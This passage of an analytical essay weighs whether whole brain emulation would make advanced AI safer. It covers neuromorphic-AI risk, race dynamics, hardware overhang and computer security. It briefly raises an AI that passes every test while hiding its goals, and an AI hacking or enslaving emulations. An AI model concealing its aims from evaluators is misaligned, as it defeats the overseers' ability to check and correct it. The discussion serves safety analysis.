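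Hanson replies in *Russell's Human Compatible* that this argument would also count against humans, whose aims are just as hard to see and control. Parents routinely have children without understanding how the children's brains work. A commenter objected that society controls humans partly with prisons and other punishments, which might not work on emulations. If one copy of a person commits a crime, it isn't clear whether a court should punish only that copy or all of them.

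Both Russell and Hanson seem partly right. A few unaltered emulations running at about human speed would be like a few unusual people, and existing institutions could probably cope with them. Russell's phrase "souped-up" suggests that he meant enhanced emulations. His objection applies best to emulations that are much faster or cleverer than people, and the claimed benefits for AI safety mostly require emulations of that kind.

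### Emulations compared with well-studied AI

When Salamon and Shulman compared emulations with AI, no AI had anything like general abilities, so they were comparing people with a machine of unknown design. By 2026, sceptics could point to real systems, and they doubt that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI that thousands of researchers had studied. AI developers can record everything that happens inside a language model and run an enormous number of tests on it. The first emulation would be a new kind of system, perhaps with faults that made her behave as if drunk or insane.

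An emulation would also be software, and its operators could record every simulated neuron. The AI's advantage would be that people had already done more work on understanding such recordings and shaping its behaviour. That advantage is probably large, but it only matters if the work has succeeded. Someone who thinks an AI could behave well in every test while hiding what it wants will still prefer an emulated person, since most people have some concern for others. But an emulated person could also hide what she wanted, and she would know a good deal about how humans detect lies.

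The sceptics also doubt that people need emulations to learn about human values. Human writing teaches language models a lot about what people value, and researchers can interview volunteers. This is a good answer to anyone who wants emulations only to study them, but it is less convincing as a reply to Salamon and Shulman, who wanted emulations to do the work of making AI safe and so needed them to care about human values as well as know about them.

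Salamon briefly considers a different order for the two technologies, in which people could build a limited AI that they could partly control, use it to develop emulations, and then have the emulations design a more advanced AI. This would keep some of the benefits of emulation even if AI was ahead. But everyone would have to stop improving AI while the emulations were being prepared, even though better AI would be easier to build and more useful in the meantime. A global moratorium might achieve this, but without one some company or government would probably keep improving AI.

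### Preferring emulations without promoting them

Shulman agreed with the supporters of emulation that it would probably be better to have emulations before AI. In an online discussion, he wrote that people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute held this view, though further analysis could easily change their minds. They believed that a world government built on emulations was more likely to go well than an AI of whatever design was easiest to build. But he thought it much less clear that speeding up emulation was the best use of extra money or effort.

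One of his reasons was that the theory needed to build safe AI might take decades however much people spent on it later, whereas governments might be able to set up rules for emulations fairly quickly. If so, early money would do more good in AI safety. But the reverse was also possible, because a group that wanted to regulate emulations might need decades to build enough political influence.

He also considered how much warning the public would have. If everyone could see emulations coming, many people with only a mild interest in the subject would start working on the risks. The few who cared about the distant future could then do more good by preparing for a technology that would arrive with less warning. By this reasoning, an additional donation may do more good elsewhere even when a technology is the most likely route to survival.

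The value of pursuing emulation also depends on its chance of success. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites a workshop that judged emulation potentially the most impactful way for neuroscience to contribute to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible. Salamon was most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation arrive before AI. She thought computing hardware would be hard to influence, and that the most likely bottleneck was the neuroscience needed to interpret brain scans, which more funding might speed up. But she warned that progress in hardware, scanning or neuroscience would also help people build brain-like AI, and she didn't know whether it would help that or emulation more.

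## The case that emulation research would produce dangerous AI first

Salamon worried that work on emulation might help people build brain-like AI more than it helped them build emulations, and this has become one of the main objections to the research. People who raise it can agree with her about how useful finished emulations would be. They point out that nobody can finish one without first learning a great deal about the brain, and that AI developers could use each discovery as soon as anyone made it. A project meant to get trustworthy people into computers before AI arrived might therefore cause a more dangerous AI to arrive sooner.

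### How a discovery about brains could become an AI

Suppose an emulation project works out how neurons in the cortex change as they learn. It tests its rules on a model of a small patch of cortex, which learns to tell sounds apart about as quickly as living tissue does. The project is still far from emulating anyone. It has not scanned a whole brain, it has only rough models of the deeper regions involved in fear, hunger and affection, and it does not know whether its rules hold up over months. But it may have found out how people learn so much from so few examples, which AI companies would want to know. A company could take the rules, ignore the rest of the brain, and train a network far larger than any human cortex to do whatever the company wanted.

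The parts of the brain that make people capable may also be easier to copy than the parts that make them kind. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, so someone who understood one patch of it would understand much of the rest. He thinks innate drives come from a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. If he is right, researchers would probably reproduce human learning long before human motives.

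*Neuromorphic AI*, a short LessWrong reference entry, gives the usual reason for thinking such an AI would be less safe than either an emulation or a de novo AI. An emulation should have the values of the person it copies, and a de novo AI might be designed cleanly enough for its makers to prove something about how it will behave. Neuromorphic AI may have neither advantage, because its makers would need to understand the brain only well enough to get the copied parts working.

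The comparison with de novo AI is less persuasive than it once was, because today's language models get their abilities from training and nobody can prove much about their behaviour either. *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* disputes the idea that brain-like machines are inherently more dangerous than other AI, since people could judge them partly by what they know about human behaviour and the brain. That is reasonable for a machine with most of a human mind, but much less reassuring if a company had copied only the brain's learning rules.

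How much a project reveals about intelligence also depends on whether it can copy a brain without understanding it, as Hanson and the Roadmap suggested it could. If so, the researchers might end up with a complete file of data on the neurons but understand no better how they produce intelligence. AI companies can record everything that happens inside a language model, but they still have no general theory of how it produces its answers.

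Byrnes doubts that anyone could emulate a brain in this way. He says even the fastest modern computer can't run Pong, a video game from 1972, in real time by simulating individual transistors. People emulate old games by working out the logic of the machine and reproducing it, and he expects brain emulation to work the same way. If so, emulation becomes practical only once researchers understand the brain's algorithms, and by then anyone who has read their work could understand them too.

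### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit, where researchers concerned about advanced AI considered whether anyone should try to speed up emulation. The group estimated an 85% chance that neuromorphic AI would arrive before emulation, using expert elicitation, which forms a collective estimate from informed people's probabilities.

It also gave humanity roughly a 14% chance of a "win" if de novo AI came first. People this pessimistic about AI would normally favor emulations, but an 85% chance of getting neuromorphic AI instead makes them much less attractive. If neuromorphic AI were certain to end badly and emulations were certain to end well, a successful push for emulation would give a 15% chance of a win, almost the same as the 14% without it. If neuromorphic AI were no worse than de novo AI, the chance would rise to about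 27%. So even a very pessimistic group could find the decision difficult.

The group ended up leaning against speeding up emulation. Its members thought that work on emulation would, if anything, make superintelligence arrive sooner, and that less time to prepare would make a good outcome less likely. They used this argument as a tiebreaker, so their other reasons were presumably fairly evenly balanced.

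When the institute published its account of the workshop, a reader asked whether the same argument also counted against speeding up de novo AI. Someone from the institute agreed that it did. The reader then suggested advancing only the parts of emulation research that would contribute least to neuromorphic AI, and thought these might be easier to find than AI work that helped only with safety.

The workshop is fairly weak evidence. By its own account, there were many shortcomings in how it elicited people's views. Attendees were probably more worried about AI than most researchers, and they could easily have influenced one another over the two days. It wasn't entirely clear what counted as a win, and one reader who was even more pessimistic wondered whether the 14% included partial successes.

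Other people at the time seem to have been less sure that the brain would be the model for AI. In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute polled people at a conference on machine intelligence and got 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. Respondents were fairly evenly divided over whether AI would be biologically inspired or completely artificial. The 85% figure compares neuromorphic AI only with emulation, so the poll doesn't contradict it. But because AI could also be completely artificial, the figure is little help in predicting which kind of machine will come first overall. By 2026, de novo AI was far ahead of both neuromorphic AI and emulation.

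According to the announcement for the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, which Sandberg co-hosted, people had worried that the neuroscience behind emulation might speed up AGI without making it safer, but had never reached a consensus.

### What the estimate does to the total risk

An 85% chance of producing neuromorphic AI first could outweigh the benefits of emulation. Suppose AI carries a 20% existential risk if nobody pushes for emulation, and neuromorphic AI carries 25%. A push for emulation produces neuromorphic AI first 85% of the time and emulations first the other 15%. Even if emulations are perfectly safe and remove all the later risk from AI, the total risk is 0.85 × 25%, or 21.25%, which is higher than the 20% risk without the push.

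The result is easy to reverse, however:

| Change to the assumptions | Total risk with a push for emulation |
|---|---|
| No change | 21.25% |
| Neuromorphic AI comes first only 70% of the time | 17.5% |
| Neuromorphic AI is no riskier than other AI (20%) | 17% |
| The emulation-first order carries a 10% risk in total | 22.75% |
| Neuromorphic AI comes first 70% of the time, and the emulation-first order carries 10% | 20.5% |

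With perfectly safe emulations, the push leaves total risk unchanged if neuromorphic AI comes first 80% of the time, or if its risk is about 23.5%. Nobody can estimate either number well enough to tell whether it is above or below that threshold. The last row shows that a modest risk from emulations can cancel the benefit of a better chance of reaching them. If neuromorphic AI is no riskier than other AI, though, the push helps whenever the emulation-first order is safer than the AI-first one, and Bostrom left open whether it is.

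All these rows assume that the push keeps de novo AI from arriving first, which now looks very unlikely. If de novo AI still comes first 90% of the time, and neuromorphic AI and emulation divide the remaining 10% in the same proportions as before, the total risk is about 20.1%, so the harm nearly disappears. But if the research also speeds up de novo AI enough to raise its risk from 20% to 20.5%, the total rises to nearly 20.6%. Most of the harm then comes from making de novo AI arrive sooner, which is the consideration the workshop used as a tiebreaker.

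### Partial successes

A 2026 essay goes further than the workshop and argues that emulation research is harmful by default. Its author agrees that a true human emulation would be very helpful, because an emulated person could make herself more intelligent and then find a way to stop AI from killing everyone. The author thinks solving nearly all the problems on the way to emulation would be great, but solving 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad. A research programme that makes real progress will most likely end up in that range.

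The author counts many things as partial brain emulations, including an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and is just as worried about the tools for making them. Researchers won't go from no data to a complete emulation of a person in one step. Some brain regions are easier to reach than others, some types of cell are rare, and some changes take milliseconds while others take days. A well-funded project would progress on these problems at different rates. Its researchers might understand the common cells of the cortex very well but still have poor models of the rarer cells that make people care about one another.

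Someone working on such a project would be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. Suppose the project knows how a brain is wired but not how quickly many of its synapses change with experience. It could adjust the unknown numbers until the model did well at some task. Researchers have already trained parts of their fruit-fly models in roughly this way. But many settings would work and few of them would match the brain, so training would make the model more capable without necessarily making it more human. In one imagined case, an emulation behaves like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly becomes more alien as its artificial learning rules take effect.

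The project could train its model to match recordings of real brains instead of rewarding it for doing a task well. This would probably help, at least where there were enough recordings. But the author points to language models, which learned to imitate human writing quite accurately without working internally the way people do. An emulation trained this way could also match its recordings and still behave differently in new situations, which include all the ones people most want emulations for.

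A project could try to avoid revealing anything useful for AI by leaving out long-term learning, on the theory that it depends on the brain's most valuable algorithms. The author thinks such an emulation would be about as useful as a modern language model, which people already have. To do the research that Salamon hoped for, emulations would have to learn, so the project would have to find out how brains learn.

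### Secrecy

A secret project could in principle do all the work and release nothing until it had emulated a complete person. The author thinks this is very implausible, because an emulation would be the most complex thing anyone had ever built and would take many years. The scan alone could need more than a thousand laboratory workers, and some of them would eventually take jobs elsewhere. Even a reliable rumour could do damage, because AI companies that heard someone had a piece of cortex learning inside a computer would know that this was possible and worth funding.

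A project could also try to copy a whole brain without understanding any of it, and destroy its work if it failed. This might be feasible with a machine that recorded every atom in a brain. With any practical method, the team would have to build and test models of small pieces. A team that could copy a whole brain could presumably have copied a small piece of cortex some time earlier.

A race would make secrecy even harder. Emulation projects would earn little until they could sell emulated human labor, so one running out of money could sell its model of cortical learning to an AI company, which could use it without a faithful emulation. A government losing the race might use what it had learned so far to improve its AI, and it wouldn't need a faithful emulation either.

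### Objections to the essay

One reader replied that a sensible project would progress from flies to mice, and then perhaps to small primates, before emulating a human, and that an emulated mouse would almost certainly never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. The author worries instead that while the project moved on to larger animals, someone else could take the mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times and train it. The same reader thought that even a chimpanzee emulation that became superintelligent would probably treat people better than a scaled-up language model would. Perhaps it would, but an AI company that wanted a product might keep the chimpanzee's ability to learn and remove its social feelings.

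The reader also argued that AI companies were progressing quickly enough without help from brains that a leak would hardly matter. The author replies that the case for emulation assumes brains do have something to offer AI. If an emulated person could quickly make herself far more intelligent when AI could not, human brains must have some important ability that AI lacks. Researchers would have got that ability into a computer before they finished the emulation, and AI developers could take it from them.

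This is a good answer to people who want emulations because they would outthink AI, but a weaker one to people who want them because of the emulations' motives. Salamon and Shulman hoped for researchers whom others could test and trust, and such a researcher could be valuable even if she had no ability that AI lacked. If AI could already do everything she could, copying parts of her brain would add little to AI's abilities. But she would then have to compete with AI that was probably much cheaper to run, so she might have little influence over what happened.

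The author admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience and to having formed these opinions recently, and allows some exceptions. For example, if another group had already discovered the brain's most dangerous algorithms but not yet turned them into a powerful AI, an emulation project couldn't reveal much more, and a hurried attempt to emulate a person might be worth the risk.

### Flourish

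The essay cites a company called Flourish as evidence that people would use brain research in this way. Flourish has $500 million in funding, according to the essay, and one of its neuroscientists reportedly wants to discover the brain's core algorithm by gathering data on the brain at several scales. Another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding, according to the essay.

The author introduces the figure for Flourish with the word "apparently", so it is best treated as unconfirmed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an online post that is sceptical about emulation for other reasons, estimates that the world spends roughly $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience. If the Flourish figure is about right, one company would have about as much as that, and well over ten times what emulation research receives annually.

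Even so, a company can search for the brain's core algorithm for years without finding it, and there may not be a single one. Flourish's existence shows that somebody wants to turn brain research into AI, which is an important step in the argument. But its existence also makes any particular emulation project less important, because a well-funded company may make the same discoveries anyway. The author replies that a determined emulation project could still add something, and that others doing harmful research is no excuse for joining them.

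### Whether mapping the brain is different

Byrnes agrees with the essay that a generic project to emulate humans would probably do more harm than good, although he holds this opinion weakly. He makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, and has argued since 2023 that some of it would be very good for AI safety.

He thinks AI developers would learn little about the cortex from a map of the whole brain that they couldn't learn already. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, a large dataset called MICrONS that covers part of it in detail, and atlases of which genes are active in each kind of cell. A connectome also records the brain at only one moment. It might help someone work out what an animal knows, but learning how the animal works out something new would be more valuable, because language models are already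 very good at using existing knowledge.

Neuroscientists know much less about the regions behind innate drives. Byrnes calls these regions the "Steering Subsystem", and estimates that neuroscientists carefully describe about ten of their few thousand groups of neurons each year. At that rate, three thousand groups would take three hundred years. A connectome could help researchers choose which groups to study first, though it would not explain compassion by itself. If they found out how the brain produces compassion, they might be able to give a brain-like AI something similar.

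He sees another advantage in working on drives. Nobody can build AGI without a powerful learning algorithm, so somebody will probably discover one eventually. But developers can build AGI without knowing how to make it compassionate, so people may never learn how unless they deliberately look. Publishing what they find would also give little help to anyone who only wanted a more capable machine.

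The essay's author is a little sympathetic to this argument. A connectome without models of the neurons wouldn't be enough for an emulation, and the author isn't sure how much it would help AI developers. But a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and the author doubts that studying innate drives would make AI much safer. Many people have said they would speed up AI only slightly in return for a lot of progress on safety, and the author thinks the results were bad. Their funders couldn't tell which projects would turn out well. The author compares funders to a buyer at a used-car lot, who should go elsewhere because they can't find the good deal, even though there probably is one.

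Byrnes thinks this goes too far. He would accept some acceleration of AI, but only in return for a great deal of safety progress, and he wants people to examine each argument instead of rejecting them all because earlier ones were bad. He seems right that some kinds of brain research can be separated from others. A project that mapped only the regions behind innate drives, and not the cortex, would be easier to defend than one that mapped the whole brain. Still, the record of such promises is a good reason to ask for more than a plausible argument.

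They also disagree about how much time remains before AGI. The author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, and hopes that treaties and a strong social stigma could delay it further. Losing two years of a long delay would then be a large loss for a small improvement in safety. Byrnes thinks that AGI will probably come sooner and that stopping basic AI research everywhere is extremely unlikely. He doesn't expect even a bare-bones human connectome until around 2040 or 2050. If AGI arrives in the next few years, such a map will come too late to do much good or harm.

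### How much faster AI would arrive

The sceptical post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to progress in AI and emulation would be a small part of neuroscience. This rough estimate comes from an appendix that Claude, Anthropic's language model, mostly wrote, and the post's author describes the appendices as less polished than the main text.

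Spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AI forward very little if that research did no more for AI than ordinary neuroscience. Suppose that a year of basic neuroscience costs $0.5 billion and brings AI forward by 1% of a year, or 3.65 days. Then $100 million pays for a fifth of that research and brings AI forward by about eighteen hours. But the essay's author thinks emulation research is much more dangerous than ordinary neuroscience, because its purpose is to get the brain's abilities into a computer. If each dollar spent on it did a hundred times as much for AI as the average dollar spent on neuroscience, $100 million would bring AI forward by 73 days.

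History somewhat supports the lower figure. Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as a simplified model of real neurons, but the methods that made recent language models so capable seem to owe little to later discoveries about the brain. The essay's author also has the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to neuroscience being hard and still at an early stage. But nobody has come close to emulating a human brain, so this history is better evidence about the effects of the next $100 million spent than about those of the last few billion before a working emulation.

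Losing even one day might matter if the research has only tiny benefits. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million of emulation research would reduce existential risk by only about 0.0003 percentage points. The estimate is so low partly because the post gives only a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would also agree to stop improving AI while researchers built them. In the earlier example, AI would carry a 60% risk today but only 30% in forty years. If the risk falls steadily in between, each day of delay reduces it by about 0.002 percentage points, so losing one day would do roughly seven times as much harm as the emulation research did good.

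If the chance of such a pause is 10% instead of 1%, the answer reverses, with a benefit of about 0.003 percentage points. But the essay's author thinks a leak would be especially damaging during a pause. Governments might be able to track large computing centres, but a few people testing ideas about learning on small computers would be very hard to find, and an emulation project would steadily supply such ideas.

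## What would make a race mild or severe

A race to build emulations could last for decades in public view, or it could be nearly over within weeks of an unexpected discovery. Which of these happens depends mostly on how much spare computing power exists when the first emulation works. Computer security matters too, because rivals would know that a project that can't protect its emulations might suddenly lose its lead.

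### Which part of the technology arrives last

Computing, scanning and neuron models are unlikely to be ready at the same time, and any of them could be last. Suppose computing is last, so scans and models are ready but one emulation needs all of the world's largest computer, which costs a billion dollars. The leading project has one emulated scientist and can't afford a second. If its rival is six months behind, the lead is worth half a year of one person's work, and few governments would risk a war over that.

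Everyone could then watch the price fall. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimates that emulations become roughly competitive with human workers when the computing for one costs about $1 million. Going from a billion dollars to a million takes ten halvings, or twenty years if the price halves every two years. That is long enough to test emulations thoroughly and pass laws about them. A project could start sooner by running its emulation slowly. At a tenth of human speed, the emulation would need a tenth of the computing power, so the project could start almost seven years earlier, but a scientist who takes ten days to do a day's work would give it little advantage.

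Now suppose that neuron models mature last. Computers become powerful enough on the same date as before, but researchers can't get a model of the cortex to learn properly until they find the missing learning rule twenty years later. Hardware is by then about 1,000 times cheaper, so a billion dollars buys 1,000 emulations, each at a price a company might pay for human labour. In a six-month lead, they could do 500 years of work. The project could also run fewer copies at higher speeds, as far as the hardware allowed.

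Rivals would have cheap computers too. If the missing rule leaked, anyone with a million dollars and a scan could run an emulation, so the number of competitors might jump from two or three to hundreds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, more teams usually means more danger. When computing is scarce, only a few governments and companies can compete, and they can keep track of each other's largest machines.

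Hanson argued in 2009 that a burst of insight is more likely than steady progress to cause a sudden and unexpected transition. Chip makers publish their plans years ahead, which nobody can do for an insight. Sandberg adds that the breakthrough might come after the field had seemed stuck for so long that society no longer thought it worth watching. So if neuron models are the obstacle, building bigger computers for brain simulation could make the eventual transition more dangerous.

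If scanning matures last, the race would probably be somewhere between mild and severe. The hardware overhang could be just as large, but scanning is mostly engineering, and Sandberg thinks scaling it up would take about a decade, like the effort to sequence the human genome. Rivals could estimate when a project would reach humans from the animals it had already emulated.

The main danger in that case is that a few brains would be copied into a great many emulations. If a scan takes a year and the available computers can run 10,000 emulations, there will be 10,000 copies of the first person before a second is scanned. Whoever chose that person would have enormous influence, and a thief could make more copies by stealing one file.

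### Whether emulation would come as a jump

Years of progress in modelling neurons could have little visible effect. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, one participant suggests that emulation is unusual because people would in a sense be stealing a technology instead of designing it. The participant compares this to picking the lock on nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps nearby. Slightly better lock-picking tools wouldn't give anyone slightly better nanotechnology, but at some point the lock would open and people would have all of it.

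Hanson seems to agree. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes Yudkowsky describing a sharp threshold in how well emulations run as the technology improves, leading to a "centralized economic shock", and Hanson replying, "Exactly." In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson calls emulation an all-or-nothing technology and expects it to displace almost all humans from their jobs over a short period.

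The threshold may be less sharp than this suggests. An emulation that works well for a week before its memory starts to fail could do many short jobs, and a later version that lasts a month could do more. Even a sharp threshold in quality would cause an economic shock only if copies were cheap. An emulated engineer who works perfectly but needs a billion-dollar computer would hardly affect the market for engineers. Hanson's short period of displacement therefore depends on a hardware overhang, or on hardware becoming cheap very quickly after emulations start to work well.

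### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common argument that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg wrote in a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that better hardware had improved AI in some areas but better software often allowed bigger jumps. Since 1970, computers had become a billion times more powerful and the number of people working in computer science had grown about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

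He blames serial bottlenecks, which are steps that researchers have to take one after another. For example, they have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Ten thousand people working for one year therefore probably can't match a thousand people working for ten years. If AI development has to wait for such steps, hardware will keep improving while it waits, and the first human-level AI will arrive with a large hardware overhang.

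If the software is easy to develop, AI should arrive early, on computers barely able to run it. An intelligence explosion could then grow at first only as fast as people could add hardware. If the software is hard to develop, AI should arrive late and suddenly. Sandberg says it is difficult to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. He expects a sudden transition to give the first mover a large advantage, tempt projects to compromise on safety, and leave most societies unprepared.

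The evidence about AI is now weaker, because AI companies have since made large gains by using more computing power. The argument is still useful for emulation, where a project can lack something that more computers can't supply, such as measurements of how living synapses change. Sandberg himself says hardware overhang applies to emulations too.

Sandberg nevertheless saw emulation as a possible way to avoid a late and sudden arrival of AI. More work on scanning and neuroscience might produce emulations while computing was still scarce. If neuroscience delayed the work, emulations would also arrive late and suddenly. If the work instead gave AI developers new insights, he thought that might be relatively good, because AI would then arrive earlier, on slower hardware. Critics of emulation research fear this leak of insights, and they disagree with Sandberg partly about whether a few more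 years of preparation are worth more than a slower intelligence explosion. Either answer was defensible in 2010, but a leak today would reach companies that already have enormous computers, so most of the benefit Sandberg saw is gone.

### A 2014 model of the order

Sandberg's Monte Carlo model estimates how likely each part is to arrive last by simulating 100,000 histories, drawing the uncertain inputs at random for each, and counting how often each result occurs. In each history, the program first picks how much detail an emulation needs, which determines how much computing it needs. It then picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing, based on past data and the assumption that progress eventually levels off. These choices give the date when a project can afford the necessary computer.

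Serious research on scanning and interpreting brains starts at a random time within thirty years. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten. Sandberg gives neuroscience a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of thirty years, because he thinks there is probably no way to estimate progress on such an open-ended problem. Emulation arrives when the slowest part does:

T(emulation) = max(T(computing), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)).

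For example, if computing is ready in 2045, scanning in 2050 and neuroscience in 2070, emulation arrives in 2070, after computing has had twenty-five more years to improve. If the price of computing halves every two years over that period, the project can run nearly 6,000 emulations for what one would have cost in 2045.

The answer depends heavily on how Sandberg extends past trends in computing:

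| Assumed path of computing | Median arrival | Computing last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, main data | 2064 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Levels off, older data | 2059 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | usually | rarely | rarely |

The dates in the first two rows leave out histories in which computers never become good enough. These histories are 20% of the total with the main data and 51% with the older data. Changing the data alone makes neuroscience the most common bottleneck instead of computing. The last row has the latest arrival because the steady curve follows the slower long-term trend in computing, without the speed-up after 2000.

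Sandberg also calculates how many emulations $1 million would buy when the technology arrives. If computing is the last requirement to be met, it would buy between a thousandth of an emulation and one emulation. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the most common results are below 1,000, though a project with $1 billion could still run up to a million emulations. In some histories, $1 million buys billions of emulations or more, mostly because the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg isn't sure how much weight these histories deserve.

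Energy needs could slow the early stages of a race. In most of his histories, an emulation needs much more power than a living brain, and in a few it needs more than the world's electricity production at the time. A state whose first emulation needed its own power station could hardly hide the project or quickly make a thousand copies.

In Sandberg's model, the date alone is a poor guide to how sudden the transition will be, which complicates the rule that early means gradual. Emulation tends to arrive earlier when neuroscience or scanning is the last requirement to be met than when computing is, partly because Sandberg assumes that serious research starts within thirty years. When emulation arrives late, the delay is often due to computing, so a late but smooth transition is quite possible if emulation needs far more computing than people expected. But if neuroscience is definitely the bottleneck,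 each further year of waiting adds to the overhang.

Sandberg warns that the results mostly combine his own guesses and should be treated with great caution. More recent evidence makes it less likely that computing will come last. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that the main barrier to better models is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that supercomputers can already run simplified models on the scale of a mammal's brain. Those models leave out a lot, so a faithful human emulation could still need much more computing.

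A shortage of data could end gradually rather than with a sudden insight. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would take almost twenty-nine years, and anyone could track it. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years over the same period, it would fall by a factor of nearly 3,000. People might therefore have plenty of warning and still face a large overhang. The warning would give governments time to prepare, but also time to start racing to run thousands of emulations.

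### Whether thieves can take computing power

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, connect the risk from emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing power, meaning that a computer's owner controls what runs on it. If computing power is easy to steal, they expect emulation to be more likely to destabilise relations between states.

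Stolen computers are harder to replace than stolen files. A careful project can keep a copy of its emulations on a disk in a vault and restore them after an attack, but it can't back up a data centre this way. The attacker can also run its own emulations on the captured computers and use them to help with the next attack.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 emulated hackers, each on a stolen computer. Every week they capture new computers equal to 50% of their total, and defenders recover 40%. The group grows by 10% a week and has about 142,000 computers after a year. If the hackers instead capture 40% a week and defenders recover 50%, only about four computers remain after a year. A modest change in the balance between attack and defence therefore determines whether the theft remains a nuisance or leads to conquest. Growth would slow as real attackers ran out of easy targets, but it might not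 slow soon enough to prevent a conquest.

Theft would also be terrible for the emulations. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, expects people to be obsessed with "mind theft", because a thief could torture or interrogate a stolen copy, or make her compete with the original for work. A thief could also question a thousand copies of the same officer separately, tell each a different lie, and compare their answers, so the copies would find it harder to hold out or mislead him than a single human prisoner would. The original officer might never know about the theft.

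Weak security gives states a reason to strike first. Suppose a first strike has a 90% chance of disabling the other side, and a failed one leads to the attacker's own defeat. A state that attacks then has a 10% chance of losing. If it waits, it loses whenever its rival attacks and succeeds, so waiting is riskier if the rival is more than about 11% likely to attack. If better security cuts a first strike's chance of success to 60%, striking is safer only if the rival is more than about 67% likely to attack. If the chance of success is 50% or less, striking is never safer than waiting. These figures leave out everything else a government would consider, but they suggest that good defences could keep a race peaceful even between states that distrust each other.

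Scarce computing also makes theft less useful. If one emulation needs a billion-dollar machine, very few thieves can run a stolen file, and the owner of such a machine will probably notice if a thief uses it. If an emulation runs on equipment a small company could buy, a thief can run it almost anywhere. A late breakthrough in neuron models, coming when computing is already cheap, would therefore make theft more tempting and the leading project more frightening.

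AI has changed the balance between attackers and defenders since 2014, because AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses in software with little human help. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses first, so the long-run effect is unclear. A hurried emulation project would probably be worse off, because it would have a lot of new software and no time to check it. *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on the forum of a science-fiction project, suggests that a highly competent AI would find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulation. The thread isn't authoritative, but the point seems right, and it matters more now that AI is so far ahead of brain emulation.

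### Open or closed research

Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness depends on whether people can secure the computers. They point to some arguments that people can, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

Openness would help mostly by making secret leads harder to get. If every project published its neuron models, a late discovery would reach all of them at about the same time, and no state would have to guess whether its rival was about to start 1,000 emulations. Outsiders could also look for faults in the software before anyone relied on it. The transition might still be sudden, since everybody's computers would be ready, but no project would be far ahead.

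If computers are insecure, the published software would let anyone who stole a scan run it, even if they couldn't have written the software themselves. Attackers could also search the software for weaknesses, which every emulation using it would share. Keeping the software secret would limit how many people could use a stolen scan, although such secrets rarely last.

A project could publish its software and neuron models but keep its scans secret, because a scan contains a person's memories and the software doesn't. Some people might want to share even their scans. Hanson imagines "open source" minds, people who let anyone copy them and put them to work, with a few restrictions. Other workers could then charge only for what they did better than the free ones, so thieves would gain less from stealing an ordinary engineer. But open-source minds wouldn't protect a general who knew military secrets,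 and they might give attackers a willing workforce.

Secure computers wouldn't stop published emulation research from helping people build neuromorphic AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats the ease with which others could take over partial brain emulations as a central question, and anyone could use a published learning rule without having to steal it. A project that shared everything could prevent a secret lead in emulation and still help AI companies build something more dangerous. It might do better to announce its milestones and keep its models of learning private. But announcements are risky too, because a team that knows a rival is just ahead may skip precautions. Eckersley and Sandberg's recommendation is therefore harder to accept for anyone who takes the risk from neuromorphic AI seriously.

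### Whether sooner is still safer

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is broadly safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They are less confident that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more people could then be emulated from the start. If laboratories had already scanned 500 people by the time the neuron models worked, all 500 could be emulated at once, and no one person's copies would dominate. But working neuron models might then be the last step, and emulation would arrive most suddenly in that case. The safest order would probably be scanning first, neuron models next and fast enough computers last.

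That order was easier to imagine in 2014. If the price of computing has halved every two and a half years since then, a breakthrough that would have given a project one emulation in 2014 would give it about 28 today on the same budget. AI companies have also built data centres that cost many times the $1 billion Sandberg allowed for a whole emulation project's computing. A government that took over a $100 billion cluster could run a hundred times as many emulations as one that spent $1 billion, a difference equal to almost seventeen years of falling prices at the same rate. Because frightened governments spend more, a race can create much of its own overhang.

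Most of those computers are busy running AI, and companies would have no reason to switch them to emulations that cost more for the same work. A government that believed emulations would help it win a war might care less about the cost.

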